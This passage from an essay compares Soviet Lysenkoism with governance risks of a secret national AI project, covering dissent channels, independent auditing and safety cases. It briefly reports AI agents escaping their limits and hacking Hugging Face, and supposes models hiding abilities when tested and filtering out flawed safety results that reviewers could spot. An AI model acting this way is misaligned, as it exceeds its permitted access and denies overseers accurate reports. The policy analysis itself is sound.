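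If this explanation is the right guide, staff need a safe way to disagree, and someone outside the sponsor's control has to hear them. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissent, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the dispute. In her version, the objector could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and could appeal. She also finds a gap in the law. It protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but experts disagree so much about the risks of AI that an employee might be unable to prove one.

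Soviet geneticists also had ways to complain. They wrote to the Central Committee and won a hearing in 1939, but party philosophers judged it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding powers is therefore more important. The president could halt a model's training at any time, even wrongly, but only the board could decide that it was safe to resume.

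Results also need to reach people the sponsor cannot silence, though the Soviet case suggests this has a limited effect. Western geneticists published criticism of Lysenko that Stalin could not suppress, but it helped their Soviet colleagues only while officials cared about Allied opinion, and it did not prevent the ban on genetics. Genetics continued abroad, however, and by the mid-1950s its discoveries had helped turn Soviet physicists against Lysenko. Publication outside the project would probably do more to shorten the time a government holds a false doctrine about AI than to stop the government from adopting one.

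### If researchers promise too much

Roll-Hansen argues that well-meaning scientists came to believe what an impatient government hoped was true. This could happen in a democracy too. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, urges the president to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to cure cancer before his term ends in January 2029. It calls this goal "very doable". The deadline is shorter than the one the party gave Soviet breeders in 1931 to produce a new wheat.

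AI companies also measure their own progress. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The same month Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research that its own models carry out with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

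These figures may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without seeing the work, and both companies gain if investors and governments believe the figures. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, describe the companies' voluntary reporting as "incomplete and uneven".

The remedy here is independent testing before anyone relies on a system. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider having accredited auditors or public bodies evaluate AI systems before a company uses them in its own research. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies. Four experts were right to ask for trials of vernalization in 1929, but officials were free to ignore them, so a project must not be able to take the next step without passing its tests. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, developers would have to present at each stage a safety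 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A large majority of the board, such as two-thirds, would have to accept it.

Deciding what the test should be is hard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents doubted that anyone could define effective limits for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Soviet officials had the same trouble with yield per hectare, a much simpler measure that left out the labour and extra seed that vernalization required.

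Testers can also share the developers' hopes. Vavilov was more competent than almost anyone to judge Lysenko, but he wanted vernalization to work because it was useful for his own collection. An AI project might already employ most people who had built advanced systems, leaving few experts to choose from as testers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from groups such as METR, which tests advanced models, though METR has also done evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic.

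### If officials spread untested claims

Vernalization spread because agricultural officials both promoted it and collected the reports on how well it worked. To prevent this, a government would have to give the two jobs to different people. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals, which warned against confusing estimating a risk with deciding what to do about it. The council did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI project to have a team that only estimates risk.

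American policy at the end of 2026 only partly separates the jobs. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that each company agreed to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in outside auditors and let a board committee review the audits. The outside auditors could supply the independent reports that officials lacked in 1931, but the companies hire them and nobody can formally enforce the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum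 internal standards by 31 January 2027.

The government is also promoting the technology. On the day of the accord, the president told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October he created a Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force must help keep America ahead in AI and, within 120 days, report on the risks and opportunities. The Soviet agriculture ministry was in a similar position when it ordered farms to vernalize seed and paid for a journal to popularize the method.

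The United States has other agencies that can investigate. Soviet officials did not investigate Lysenko's methods until after Khrushchev's fall, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has already opened an inquiry into several AI companies. Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. However, Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating an industry he is helping to promote.

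### Why false claims about AI should be easier to correct

Researchers can often test a claim about AI in days, while Soviet farms needed several harvests to test vernalization. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems looked for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of another model. Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measured these faults.

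The best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop their own methods, which did less well. Anyone with the benchmarks and the models could repeat the measurements.

Rival laboratories also have the expertise to notice a false claim and a commercial reason to expose it. Outsiders were useful in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report.

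American AI researchers can also criticize their employers without risking arrest. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that year asking the industry to slow down. Soviet scientists did not sign a comparable letter against Lysenko until 1955, two years after Stalin's death.

### Inside a single secret project

A single national project would leave no rival laboratory in the country. Forethought argues that fewer people would then have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. The government could write safeguards into the project's rules, but it could abandon them more easily than companies could end competition. Laboratories abroad would remain, but employees who cited foreign critics might look disloyal, as Zhebrak did after 1947.

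A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one set of rules for pausing could apply to everyone, so a careless competitor could not profit by ignoring them. But Forethought thinks a single project might make racing with China worse. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends giving each approach to AI safety its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. Separate teams would help keep the project from adopting one official doctrine, which Stalin's preference for a single authority in each science encouraged in the Soviet Union.

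The project's own staff could still run fast tests, but nobody else could. When a company sells a model, its users find faults and complain. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that systems used only inside a developer produce no such feedback, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes them as the least transparent to other researchers. Quick results that nobody outside the project can check deserve little more trust than reports from Lysenko's own trial plots.

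Secrecy would make dissent harder, though it would not bring back terror. An engineer who had lost an argument inside the project could not describe the problem in public without breaking secrecy laws, and would have no other laboratory in the country to move to. Fear of retaliation has often kept American officials from using dissent channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation.

Secrecy and state control do not lead to Lysenkoism by themselves, since Soviet physicists built a working bomb in a secret project under Stalin. Their project had a clear test, because the bomb would either explode or not. An AI project would have similar tests of what its systems can do. If officials claimed that a system could find flaws in software, for example, the staff could give it software and see. But these tests may not show whether the staff can control the systems, so a project could make real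 progress in building powerful systems while its staff held false beliefs about controlling them.

### Claims as slow to test as a crop

It is much harder to test whether a system will keep doing what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than its supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have to measure something else that they hope will track it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a model may recognize when it is being tested and hide its abilities or aims. A farm that tried a bad method could weigh the harvest and choose differently the next year, but people might not get a second chance after losing control of a very powerful system.

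If AI systems do the safety research, their mistakes may also be hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that developers optimize such systems for human approval, so the remaining errors will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. This can happen even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a system produces 100 flawed safety results and learns to drop the 90 whose flaws its reviewers can spot. The other ten would look sound to those reviewers, even on a second reading. The questionnaires about vernalization could mislead Soviet officials in a similar way, by filtering out bad news.

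Medical claims are slow to test too. An AI system might suggest a cancer drug within days, but doctors would need years of patient trials to learn whether it worked. Chan and colleagues similarly contrast AI research, where systems get quick feedback, with biology, where they often have to wait for real-world results.

Independent testers can quickly settle a claim about a benchmark, but when a claim takes a long time to test, they may have to say that nobody knows yet. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers cannot yet write full safety cases for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that required them would probably have to pause. The project's leaders would not want to hear this if they believed they were racing China. Vavilov's estimate of how long it would take to develop a new crop variety was just as unwelcome to Stalin, and Lysenko offered a shorter one.
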